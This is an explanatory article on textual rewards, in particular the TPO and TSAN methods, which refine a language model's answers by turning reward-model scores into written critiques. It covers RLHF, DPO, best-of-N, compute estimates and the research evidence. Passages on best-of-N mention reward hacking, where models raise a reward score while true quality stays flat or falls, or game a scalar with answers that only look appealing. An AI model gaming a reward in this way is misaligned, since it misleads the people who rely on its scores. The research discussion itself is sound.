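# Textual rewards: using written critiques to refine a language model's answers over several rounds

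## What is a textual reward, and where did the idea come from?

A textual reward is a written critique of a language model's answer that takes the place of a numerical score. Systems that judge answers automatically often return a number with no explanation of what was good or bad about the text. In methods based on textual rewards, a language model writes down why one answer scored better than another, uses that explanation to suggest improvements, and rewrites the answer, usually more than once. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the term "textual reward" to describe the central method of this kind, called TPO for short.

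### Scores without reasons

The method uses two models. The policy model is the language model that writes and revises the answers. The reward model takes a query and an answer and returns one number, the scalar reward, which estimates how much people would like that answer.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a request for the best universities at which to study robotics. The policy model produced four answers, which the reward model scored −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The answer scored −0.3 lists five universities with a remark on each, while the one scored −6.5 names only MIT. A reader can guess why the scores differ, but cannot tell from the scores alone whether the reason is the number of universities, the detail, the layout or the length.

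Such numbers come from human comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the recipe that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair in each ranking. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$, training minimises

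$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the scalar reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Under this loss the difference between two scores is the log odds that a labeller prefers the one answer to the other. If the robotics scores came from a model of this type, the gap of 6.2 between best and worst amounts to a prediction that about 998 labellers in 1,000 would choose the list of five. The gap of 1.3 between the two lowest answers predicts a much less lopsided vote, about 79 in 100.

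The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it, and the minus signs in the example have no meaning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constant can even differ between queries without changing any predicted preference, so it is risky to compare a score on robotics with one on cooking. The reward model also predicts people's preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues held out one group of labellers at a time, their reward models predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other a little under three-quarters of the time.

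Training is where developers usually spend these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then trained the reward model, then let the policy model generate answers and adjusted its weights towards higher reward. Leaving aside a further term that some of their runs added, the quantity to maximise was

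$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. The procedure worked well enough that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

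Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the reward can be written in terms of the best policy under the RLHF objective: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the query. That term cancels when two answers to the same query are compared. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself, which developers can minimise directly on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the dispreferred one less probable, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied scores rank in the wrong order.

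### Using scores while the model answers

RLHF and DPO both build the preference into the model's weights, so a developer who wants a different preference has to train again. A developer can also leave the weights alone and use the reward model when the language model answers. The simplest way is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model generates N answers independently, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In the robotics example, N is four and the user receives the answer that scored −0.3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, describes this as using the reward model to rerank finished answers. Best-of-N sampling needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

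Best-of-N also inherits every flaw of the reward model. The more answers one draws, the more likely one of them is to score well for a bad reason. When the score rises while true quality stays flat or falls, this is generally called reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it more strictly, requiring a threshold beyond which further optimisation, such as a larger N, keeps raising the reward model's score while the true reward falls below its value at the threshold. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) found that best-of-N is still open to hacking when judged by win rate, which is based on pairwise comparisons between answers. They propose a variant that provably removes the problem.

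Best-of-N is also limited to choosing among existing answers, so if all four robotics answers leave out admission requirements, the winner does too. TPO starts from the same scored answers but then writes new ones. Li and colleagues describe training as a search for weights $\theta$ that make good answers likely. They describe TPO as keeping $\theta$ fixed and searching for a piece of text $\phi$, derived from the critique, that makes good answers likely when added to the prompt.

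The chosen and rejected responses are the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers found so far. The critique is the policy model's explanation of why the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one, and the revision instructions are the changes it suggests based on the critique. Li and colleagues call these the "textual loss" and the "textual gradient", names that go back to an earlier system. A round is one pass of scoring, critique, instructions and rewriting. The width, N, is the number of answers per round, and the depth, D, is the number of rounds. At depth zero, TPO is the same as best-of-N.

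In the robotics example, the critique describes the chosen response as more comprehensive and criticizes the rejected one for mentioning only one university. Revisions based on the critique are meant to raise the scores from one particular reward model, so those scores are the guiding reward. Because the method is built to raise the guiding reward, a rise doesn't by itself show that the answers got better. Showing that requires a benchmark, judge or human rating that wasn't used to guide the revisions.

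### Where a critique gets its information

The argument for textual rewards begins with the weaknesses of scalar rewards, which rate an answer with a single number. According to *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), scalar rewards carry far less information than written feedback and are often impossible to interpret. The motivation for *Text2Grad*, a method that trains on critiques, is that scalar rewards hide the detailed reasons for success or failure. *Textual Self-attention Network* (2025), which presents a successor to TPO, adds that capable models can easily game a single number with answers that only look appealing.

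These complaints fit best where feedback starts as words and is then reduced to a score, for instance when a user leaves a comment, or when a judging model writes out its reasoning and training keeps only the final score. A textual reward starts as a number with no reasons attached, so the policy model has to supply any reasons in the critique from its own comparison of the two answers. The critique can still be useful, since knowing which answer won may be enough to direct attention to a real difference between them. But the argument that written feedback is richer than a score applies to feedback that started as words, so one should ask where the information in any critique came from.

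Researchers have given at least three answers to that question. With a textual reward, the information from outside the policy model is a score, and the critique is an attempt to put that score into words.

A critic with access to outside information, such as the correct answer, can include it in the critique. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, gives an example with two critiques of a mathematics solution. One states only that the solution is incorrect, while the other adds that the correct answer is 7/25. A model that receives the longer critique can improve its final answer by copying, in which case the improvement reflects the leaked answer more than any skill at using criticism. Tests and other tools also supply outside information. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists systems that revise code after running it through a compiler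 or unit tests, and others that consult search engines or calculators. This feedback may be excellent, but it contains facts that no reward model's score could convey.

At the other extreme, the policy model criticises its own answer with no score and no outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction. The method made the models of the time perform worse on reasoning tasks, and some of the earlier successes had depended on "oracle labels", which indicated whether the current answer was right. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), similarly distinguishes feedback that a model generates by itself from feedback that draws on tools, retrieved documents or correct answers, and treats models fine-tuned for correction as a further source of feedback.

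The name textual reward belongs only to critiques translated from a score, and those are the subject. Informed critics and unscored self-criticism are useful as comparisons. An informed critic gives an idea of how far a critique can take a model when its content is known to be right. Unscored self-criticism gives the baseline that any translated critique has to beat, because a policy model that revises equally well without the reward model has no need of one. (Self-refinement, in the usage adopted here, means revision from critiques that a model writes of its own answer, with or without a score. TPO is therefore a form of it.)

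### From language as a reward channel to TPO

Researchers proposed using language to convey rewards several years before TPO. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research programme in which a system learns a reward model from a user's feedback and then uses it to train an agent. They suggested that users might give this feedback in ordinary sentences, which software would translate into the rigid format of the reward model's training data. TPO does the reverse, turning rewards into words. They also hoped that language would make reward models easier to interpret, provided the training did not produce rationalisations.

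*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) turned critique and revision into a working procedure. The Anthropic researchers had a model criticise its own answers to harmful requests using written principles drawn at random from a set of 16, then rewrite the answers. Each request went through four rounds of critique and revision, with no score guiding the rewriting. The researchers then trained on the revised answers, so the critiques also affected the model's weights.

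Two papers from March 2023 moved the loop to the point when the model answers. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model drafted an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, up to four times, with no training and no reward model. The gain averaged about 20 percentage points across seven tasks but never exceeded 0.2 points in mathematics. The feedback was the problem, because for 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's comment was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose above five points. These results are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about current models, but they show why it matters whether a critique uses an outside signal.

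*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) supplied such a signal and is the closest ancestor of the textual reward. An evaluator gives an attempt at a task a score, often just success or failure. A language model turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written reflection, and the system keeps the last few reflections in the prompt for the next try. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. On one set of factual questions, however, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the expected one, so part of the evidence for *Reflexion* comes from scores that depended on the correct answer, much as an informed critic's feedback does.

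The vocabulary of losses and gradients comes from *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024). In ordinary training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. *TextGrad* uses a language model's written criticism instead, passing it back through a chain of model calls so that each piece of text receives comments on how to improve it. The paper acknowledges that this is a metaphor. The text being revised can be a prompt meant for many queries or a single answer to one query, and the paper calls the second case instance optimisation. With GPT-4o, *TextGrad* solved 36% of hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, compared with 31% for *Reflexion*. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*.

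TPO is instance optimisation with a reward model as the judge. Li and colleagues released it in January 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. They built it on *TextGrad*, kept its prompts for deriving and applying suggestions, and wrote a new prompt for the step before, in which the policy model compares the chosen response with the rejected one. Their contribution was to connect this loop to a model of human preferences, the kind of scorer that RLHF uses in training. *Reflexion* had mostly relied on signs that a task had succeeded or failed. Li and colleagues relied on the policy models' existing ability to follow instructions, without training any of them to write or act on critiques.

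## How does one round turn scores into a critique and a critique into a new answer?

In each round of TPO, the policy model writes one critique, then one set of revision instructions, then several rewrites of the best answer so far. The reward model scores the rewrites, and an ordinary program keeps the records and picks the next pair of answers to compare.

### The algorithm

Let $x$ be the query, $\mathcal{M}$ the policy model and $\mathcal{R}$ the reward model. Li and colleagues start by sampling N answers from $\mathcal{M}$, with enough randomness (a temperature of 0.7) that the answers differ. The reward model scores each one, and the program stores answers and scores together in a cache:

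$$\mathbf{C} = \{(v_i, \mathcal{R}(v_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}.$$

A round then goes as follows.

1. Select the chosen response $v$, which has the highest score in the cache, and the rejected response $\hat{v}$, which has the lowest.
2. Write the critique: $\mathcal{L} \leftarrow \mathcal{M}(P_{\text{loss}}(x, v, \hat{v}))$.
3. Derive revision instructions from the critique: $\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} \leftarrow \mathcal{M}(P_{\text{grad}}(\mathcal{L}))$.
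4. Sample N rewrites that follow the instructions: $\{v_{\text{new}}^{(j)}\}_{j=1}^{N} \leftarrow \mathcal{M}\big(P_{\text{update}}(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v})\big)$.
5. Score the rewrites and add them to the cache.

Each $P$ is a prompt template, a fixed set of instructions with gaps for the answers or the feedback. The symbol $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial v$ stands for a few paragraphs of advice, not an actual derivative. After D rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring answer in the cache, which can come from any round.

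Because the cache keeps every answer, the best score cannot fall from one round to the next. TPO therefore never returns an answer that scores lower than the one best-of-N would have picked from the same first N answers. This would be true even if the critiques were nonsense, because it depends only on keeping the best answer.

A new answer replaces the rejected response in the cache only if it scores lower. If the rewrites are any good, the worst answer from the initial sample therefore remains the rejected response in every later round. The policy model then keeps comparing an improving answer with the same poor one. Their differences get easier to describe, but describing them may help less and less in finding what the better answer still lacks.

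### What the policy model reads

The critique prompt contains the query and two responses, labelled as chosen and rejected. It instructs the policy model to go through the strengths and weaknesses of each and explain why one is "chosen or rejected". The model must be concise and must not answer the query itself. The prompt leaves out the scores and the other N − 2 answers, so the only information from the reward model that a critique can use is which answer scored highest and which scored lowest. It can't take into account whether the gap was a tenth of a point or six points.

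The other two prompts come from TextGrad, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed them for any kind of text, including code and prompts. The prompt for deriving revision instructions casts the model as a "gradient (feedback) engine" and tells it not to propose a new version, since a separate call does the rewriting. It also tells the model to give no feedback if the text already works well. The template has a slot for a description of the text under revision, which TPO fills with "a chosen response". The suggestions therefore concern the better of the two answers, and the weaker one serves only as a contrast.

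The rewriting prompt includes a warning that the feedback may be noisy, so the model should identify which parts are important and correct. The model must put the improved text between two markers so the program can extract it and use it directly. Li and colleagues regard this filled-in prompt as the text $\phi$ that TPO searches for.

Taken literally, the rewrite formula gives the model only the revision instructions, but in TextGrad's implementation the model also receives the current text and the exchange it came from. A case study from Li and colleagues is consistent with this. A user asks about AI tools for 2D animation. The chosen response lists seven tools and the rejected one lists five, and the revision instructions recommend grouping the tools by audience and adding prices. The rewrite does both. It also includes Animaker, which appears in the rejected response but not in the chosen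 response or the instructions. The model may have thought of Animaker independently, or it could have taken it from the rejected response. The rewrite gives specific prices for several products, but no step in the round checks them, because the reward model judges only the finished text.

### The robotics example, step by step

In the robotics example, N is four and the cache starts with answers scored −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The program takes the answer scored −0.3, a list of five universities with remarks, as the chosen response, and the answer scored −6.5, which names only MIT, as the rejected one. The other two answers stay in the cache but are not used in the critique. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect the prompt, so the policy model would have received the same one if the best answer had scored −0.3 and the worst −0.6.

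The critique favours the list for being more comprehensive. The revision instructions include suggestions to add more on programmes, professors and facilities, and to cover student life, job placement rates and industry partnerships.

The list of five also lacked job placement rates, so they cannot explain why it beat the answer about MIT. The suggestion to include them comes from the policy model's own standard for a good answer to this question. Similarly, in the case study on finding water in the desert, the instructions recommend citing sources, although neither answer had cited any. The critique at least starts from the reward model's ranking of two answers, but the instructions can add anything, and the reward model only scores the rewrites afterwards.

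The four rewrites bring the cache to eight answers. If one of the rewrites scores above −0.3, it becomes the chosen response for the next round. Otherwise, the old list of five remains the chosen response. If no rewrite scores below −6.5 either, the MIT answer remains the lowest-scoring one, and the next critique differs from the last only because sampling is random.

### Calls and computing cost

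For most of their benchmark tests, Li and colleagues used a width of five and a depth of two. The policy model first writes five answers. Each round then takes seven more calls, for one critique, one set of instructions and five rewrites. Two rounds bring the total to $5 + 2 \times 7 = 19$ calls, and the reward model scores 15 answers. With width $N$ and depth $D$, TPO makes $N + D(N+2)$ calls to the policy model and scores $N(D+1)$ answers. The largest setting in the paper, with a width of 20 and a depth of five, requires 130 calls and 120 scored answers.

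TPO's default setting makes only four more calls than best-of-N on 15 answers, but the difference in waiting time is larger. Best-of-N can generate all its answers at once, while TPO must finish the critique before writing the instructions, and the instructions before starting a rewrite. Two rounds therefore require seven consecutive stages of generation.

Li and colleagues estimate that each query takes about 9.3 PFLOPs for a policy model with 70 billion parameters (a PFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations). A rough check gives a similar figure. The model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it processes. At 4,096 tokens, their assumed maximum length, one call would take about 0.57 PFLOPs, so 9.3 PFLOPs is enough for about 16 calls.

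Li and colleagues compare this with training the same starting model by DPO, using preference pairs that the same reward model had picked. Training on 64,000 examples took an estimated 72,840 PFLOPs. According to the paper, TPO uses less than 0.01% of that compute, but the correct figure is 0.013%, as printed on their conference poster.

Both percentages compare a single query with a whole training run, so they are a poor guide to which method uses less compute in practice. DPO training happens once, while TPO uses extra compute on every query. Dividing DPO's 72,840 PFLOPs by TPO's 9.3 PFLOPs per query gives a break-even point of about 7,800 queries. The DPO-trained model also uses compute to answer each query, and counting 0.57 PFLOPs per answer moves the point to about 8,300. The training estimate appears to omit the compute for sampling five answers per query to build the preference pairs,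 which would raise the break-even point further. But if compute grows in proportion to the number of calls, the largest TPO setting breaks even after only about 1,100 queries.

A busy public chatbot would quickly exceed any of these numbers. TPO does offer a saving to someone who wants to try out a reward model, or who needs one preference for a few hundred queries and a different one the next week.

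### Merging several answers: TSAN

TPO builds each round on one good answer, although the runner-up may have been better in some respect. *Textual Self-attention Network*, published in November 2025 and presented at the AAAI-26 conference, introduces a variant called TSAN that merges several high-scoring answers by imitating self-attention in prose. Self-attention is the operation most language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. The model compares a "query" vector with a set of "key" vectors, converts the matches into numerical weights, and adds up a set of "value" vectors in proportion to those weights.

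The user's question is the query. The program takes the top $k$ answers by score, with $k$ set to four in the main experiments, and joins them into one numbered text that serves as both keys and values. In one call, the language model writes an analysis of how relevant each answer is and what it does well, which takes the place of numerical weights. In a second call, the model reads the question, the analysis and the answers, and writes a merged answer $y_{\text{agg}}$.

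The critique comes next, and it covers more than the answer. The prompt also requests improvements to the two prompts that produced the analysis and the merged answer. *Textual Self-attention Network* writes the result as three pieces of feedback,

$$L_{\text{text}} = (\nabla_{y_{\text{agg}}}, \nabla_{P_{\text{att}}}, \nabla_{P_{\text{agg}}}),$$

where $P_{\text{att}}$ is the analysis prompt and $P_{\text{agg}}$ the merging prompt. The procedure thus revises its own instructions while it works on a single query. TextGrad's two prompts turn the critique into revision instructions and then into M new answers, with M also set to four. The reward model scores the merged answer and the new ones, and the best four answers in the cache go into the next round.

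With four initial answers, three rounds take at least 28 calls and produce 19 scored answers. The paper's compute estimate is 11.78 PFLOPs per query, about a quarter more than TPO's. At that rate, the break-even point against DPO falls to about 6,200 queries.

TSAN uses the reward model differently from TPO. The scores determine which four answers the model merges, but the critic then assesses the merged answer without seeing its score or a rejected response to compare it with. The program sorts the answers before numbering them, but nothing in the published prompts indicates that the order matters. The critique is therefore closer to unscored self-criticism than to a textual reward, although the surrounding loop selects answers by score.

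The paper's criticism that earlier methods critique and revise a single candidate is a little unfair to TPO, whose critic reads two answers and whose rewrites can apparently borrow from the worse one. The more telling difference is which answers each method uses alongside the best one. TPO uses the worst answer available, which makes for a clear contrast but offers little worth borrowing, while TSAN uses the next three best.

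One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong. The user's message describes an AI that is "channeling pure love" and invites a dialogue on love, time and consciousness. The four candidate replies are nearly interchangeable, and in the written analysis the model praises them all for emotional intelligence, openness and curiosity, which provides almost no guidance for merging them. The merged reply opens with the words "Synthesized Output" and lists its own key features. After the critique and rewriting, one of the four new replies still contains a statement that an attention mechanism analysed the material. The model confused the instructions with the answer, a mistake that a long chain of prompts gives it many chances to make.

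### How far the comparison with gradient descent goes

TPO and TSAN both borrow their vocabulary from gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Training starts with a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ performs. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm moves the weights the opposite way:

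$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta).$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far they move. For a smooth loss and a small enough step,

$$L(\theta - \alpha \nabla L) \approx L(\theta) - \alpha \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2,$$

which means that the loss falls unless the gradient is already zero. If the step is too large, the approximation fails and the loss can rise.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues transferred this scheme to systems that chain several model calls together. Suppose a prompt and a question go into a language model, which produces a prediction, and another call evaluates the prediction. To improve the prompt, TextGrad works backwards. A model reads the evaluation and writes criticism of the prediction. It then reads the prompt, the prediction and that criticism, and writes down how the prompt should change. In their notation,

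$$\frac{\partial \text{Evaluation}}{\partial \text{Prompt}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\Big(\text{Prompt}, \text{Prediction}, \frac{\partial \text{Evaluation}}{\partial \text{Prediction}}\Big).$$

This copies the chain rule of calculus, which computes how an early quantity affects a later one by working through the quantities in between. When a text feeds into several later steps, TextGrad joins the criticisms from all of them, as calculus would add the derivatives. A system with $n$ links needs at most $n$ extra calls to produce the feedback, and a further call applies it to the text. Momentum smooths gradient descent by taking past steps into account, and TextGrad can imitate it by giving the model that rewrites a text the earlier versions as well. In one example, revision turned a short prompt for counting problems into a more detailed one and raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%.

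In TPO the chain has only one link, from the answer to the critique, so it doesn't need the chain rule. The rest of the analogy is a set of corresponding parts, some of which match more closely than others.

In TPO's analogy to gradient descent, the answer takes the place of the weights, the critique the loss, and the revision instructions the gradient. Unlike losses, which are numbers that can be compared from step to step, critiques have no order. TPO is actually meant to lower the negative of the reward score, which the critique does not contain. The revision instructions are randomly sampled, so a second attempt might recommend something else, whereas a true gradient is fully determined by the loss and the current weights.

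The rewrite corresponds to the step in gradient descent, but nothing corresponds to the step size $\alpha$. The model may change one sentence or replace the whole answer, and no setting makes the change small enough to guarantee an improvement. To compensate, TPO samples several rewrites and keeps the old answer if none of them scores higher, neither of which basic gradient descent does.

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, defend a looser comparison between written feedback and gradients. They accept that written feedback is not a literal gradient, sometimes contradicts itself, and lacks gradient descent's guarantee of convergence. But they argue that a method that receives only scores or preferences has to try changes more or less blindly, and slows down drastically as the number of possible changes grows. A gradient indicates which way to go, and feedback such as "needs more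 defined horn shape", for a drawing of a unicorn, similarly rules out most of the changes one might otherwise try. Under idealised assumptions, they show that search guided by such feedback converges at a rate that does not depend on the effective number of dimensions, while search by score alone gets exponentially worse as that number grows. They offer this result as motivation, not as a guarantee for real text.

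The argument depends on feedback that correctly indicates how to improve an output. In the drawing experiments of Lee and colleagues, the model that chose between two pictures also explained its choice. In their experiments on drug molecules, the feedback included simulated binding results and comparisons with known compounds. TPO's reward model gives no reasons, so the policy model has to guess what to change from two examples. The argument applies to TPO if those guesses are good. Otherwise, TPO is trying changes and keeping the ones that score well, which is the blind search that the feedback was supposed to replace.

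### Testing the analogy on prompts

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether written feedback behaves like a gradient. They worked on prompt optimisation, the search for one prompt that serves a whole class of questions. *STEVE* (2026), which presents a method for stabilising this kind of search, defines the goal as the prompt $p$ that maximises

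$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{S}(M(p,x),y)\big],$$

the average score of the model's answers over questions $x$ with correct answers $y$. In the usual loop, one model answers the questions, another compares its answers with the correct ones and writes a critique, and a third rewrites the prompt. The critic normally knows the right answer, which TPO's critic does not.

The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. The researchers trained each prompt on 30 questions and tested it on others. The full procedure, which uses separate calls to criticise the answer, criticise the prompt and rewrite the prompt, consistently produced prompts that did better than the unoptimised one. However, most of the other results expected if feedback worked like a gradient did not occur.

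Melcer and colleagues compared the chain of separate calls with a single call that read the evaluation and wrote a new prompt directly. The chain did significantly better only on the logic puzzles, and only when each new prompt replaced the old one without first being tested on separate validation questions. On arithmetic, the single call may have been better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

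The researchers then gave the critic wrong answers as if they were correct. They found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks, whereas a network trained on wrong labels learns the wrong thing. Removing the answers altogether did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles. The researchers also saw no overfitting, in which a network trained repeatedly on a few examples improves on those but not on new ones. Accuracy on the 30 questions was about the same after ten passes through them as after one. Training prompts on consistently wrong answers did not make the model reproduce those answers either.

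Their explanation is that the critiques mostly lead to general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep the answer short, and rarely to lessons from a particular question. This kind of advice doesn't depend much on whether the labels are right.

One of their best prompts for the logic puzzles improved because of a false critique. In these puzzles it is occasionally impossible to work out whether a character is lying, and the right answer is then "unknown". The model had answered "unknown" for all three characters in one puzzle. The critic, a language model that did not see the correct answer in this version of the experiment, wrongly replied that all three were telling the truth. Later feedback generalized this into a claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and a forceful instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely was added to the prompt. Accuracy rose because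 the model had been answering "unknown" far too often and was usually wrong when it did. A mistaken critique can therefore still raise the next version's score, and the same could happen in TPO, where a rewrite only has to score higher.

The same researchers also varied the number of candidate prompts per step on the logic puzzles, in a setting where checking new prompts against validation questions had helped. With five candidates, checking did significantly better than accepting every new prompt, but with one candidate it did not. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having more chances to find a good prompt rather than from blocking bad ones. TPO samples five rewrites per round by default, so some of its improvement could likewise come from the extra samples rather than from the advice they all follow.

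Melcer and colleagues used only one model, their results varied a good deal between runs, and their tests had a reasonable chance of detecting only large effects. They ran each condition with a validation check only five times in the main comparisons, but ran each number of candidates 15 times in the later test. Their findings about prompts also may not apply to single answers. A prompt has to work for many questions, so general advice is useful there, whereas an answer about robotics courses can benefit from a remark that applies to nothing else. In TPO, the closest equivalent of a wrong label would be to swap the names of the chosen and rejected responses before the policy model writes its critique.

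## Do revised answers score higher on the reward that guided them?

For most models tested, the answers TPO returns score higher on the guiding reward than the model's ordinary answers. Part of that rise would occur even if revising didn't improve the answers, because the program keeps the highest-scoring of many attempts. Estimates of how much the revisions contribute depend on which scores one compares.

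### What keeping the best answer guarantees

The cache keeps every answer, so its best score cannot fall, even if the rewrites are gibberish. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about optimisation in general. Letting a search consider more possibilities cannot lower the best attainable score, but that doesn't mean each step of an actual search makes progress.

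Even if the critiques had no effect, the best score would normally rise with more rounds and more answers per round, because there would be more answers to choose from. If every rewrite were just another independent answer and scores followed a normal distribution, the best of five answers would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 15 (TPO's default total) 1.74, and the best of 120 (its largest total) about 2.6.

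The effect can be large. The four robotics answers averaged about −3.9, so picking the best one, at −0.3, gains 3.6 points over a typical answer before any revision takes place. (Li and colleagues chose that example as an illustration, and its scores may be more spread out than usual.)

*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for training. Raising the mean reward improves the average sample, while a system that returns the best of N samples depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. For TPO, the average score of the newly sampled answers is the better evidence of improvement because it can fall, as it did with one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

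### The experiments

Li and colleagues applied TPO to three main policy models. They call the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-70B-SFT unaligned because it had learned from example answers but not from preferences. The other two, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409, had already been trained on preferences.

For comparison, they used Llama-3.1-70B-DPO, the model from the compute estimates above. They had trained it with DPO on the best and worst of the unaligned model's five answers to each query in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The two methods are closely comparable because TPO also uses the best and worst of a few answers, scored by the same reward model.

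The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (FsfairX) guided the revisions for every policy model. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the unaligned model with a second reward model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (Tulu).

The queries came from six benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 (805 queries) and Arena-Hard (500) test how well a model follows instructions, and BeaverTails (700) and XSTest (450) test safety. The rest were 500 queries sampled from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 500 mathematics problems from MATH-500.

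The researchers sampled five answers per round. To track progress, they ran five rounds and averaged the rewards of the answers sampled in each. For the benchmark results, they ran two rounds and evaluated the answer that TPO returned, which was the best in the cache. Four of the six benchmarks have their own measures of success. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails have no official measure, so the researchers reported the average FsfairX reward for these two. When FsfairX also guided the revisions, those averages show only how well TPO raised the reward it was optimizing.

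### How the average changed from round to round

The average reward of the sampled answers rose over the five rounds for all three main models, with the largest gain in the first round. After two rounds, the unaligned model's average matched or exceeded those of Llama-3.1-70B-DPO and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with either reward model as the guide. Li and colleagues add on their conference poster that the unaligned model benefits more from further rounds because better answers keep emerging in the later ones.

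Unlike the best score, these averages could have fallen, so they are real evidence that the rewrites score higher than the first attempts. They are weaker evidence that the critiques help, because the first five answers are independent but every rewrite starts from the chosen response. If the policy model made no use of the critiques and copied the chosen response with small random changes, the average would still jump in the first round from the level of a typical answer to roughly the level of the best of five. It would then rise slowly as the program kept selecting the higher-scoring copies. This curve would have the same general shape as the published one. To find out whether the critique contributes, one has to compare TPO with rewriting that lacks it.

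### What the returned answers scored

With FsfairX as the guiding reward model and two rounds of five answers each, the average reward on HH-RLHF rose from −4.1 to −0.6 for the unaligned model, from −0.5 to 1.3 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and from −0.4 to 1.1 for Mistral-Small. On BeaverTails, it rose from −6.4 to −3.6 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and from −5.2 to −3.4 for Mistral-Small. With TPO, the unaligned model reached −4.8 on BeaverTails, higher than Llama-3.1-70B-DPO (−6.7) or Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (−6.4) without TPO.

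Scores on different queries aren't comparable, so only changes on the same set of queries are meaningful here. If FsfairX's scores are log odds of the kind described earlier, a gap of 3.5 points between two answers predicts that about 97 in 100 labellers would prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 1.8 points predicts that about 86 in 100 would.

Much of the change could still come from selection, since the scores before TPO are for ordinary answers and those after it are for the best of 15. If the unaligned model's scores on a given query had a standard deviation of two points, the best of 15 unrevised answers would score about 3.5 points above average, which would match the entire rise from −4.1 to −0.6.

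The poster gives a rough idea of how much of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's gain came from better answers overall and how much from picking the best one. It shows the model's average reward over five rounds, apparently on HH-RLHF, on an axis labelled only up to about 0.6. The average new answer therefore gained at most about 1.1 points, while the returned answer had gained 1.8 after two rounds. This suggests that at least 0.7 of those 1.8 points came from picking the best answer. For the unaligned model on HH-RLHF, the axis labels run from −5 to −1, while the returned answers in the largest setting averaged 0.4.

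Selection also affects the comparison between TPO and training. Llama-3.1-70B-DPO and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were scored without selecting from 15 answers. When both 70-billion-parameter models from the main experiments use TPO, the one with preference training still scores higher on HH-RLHF, at 1.3 against −0.6, but its lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.9. Two rounds of TPO thus made up for about half of what preference training had added, at least as measured by FsfairX, and the two methods worked well together.

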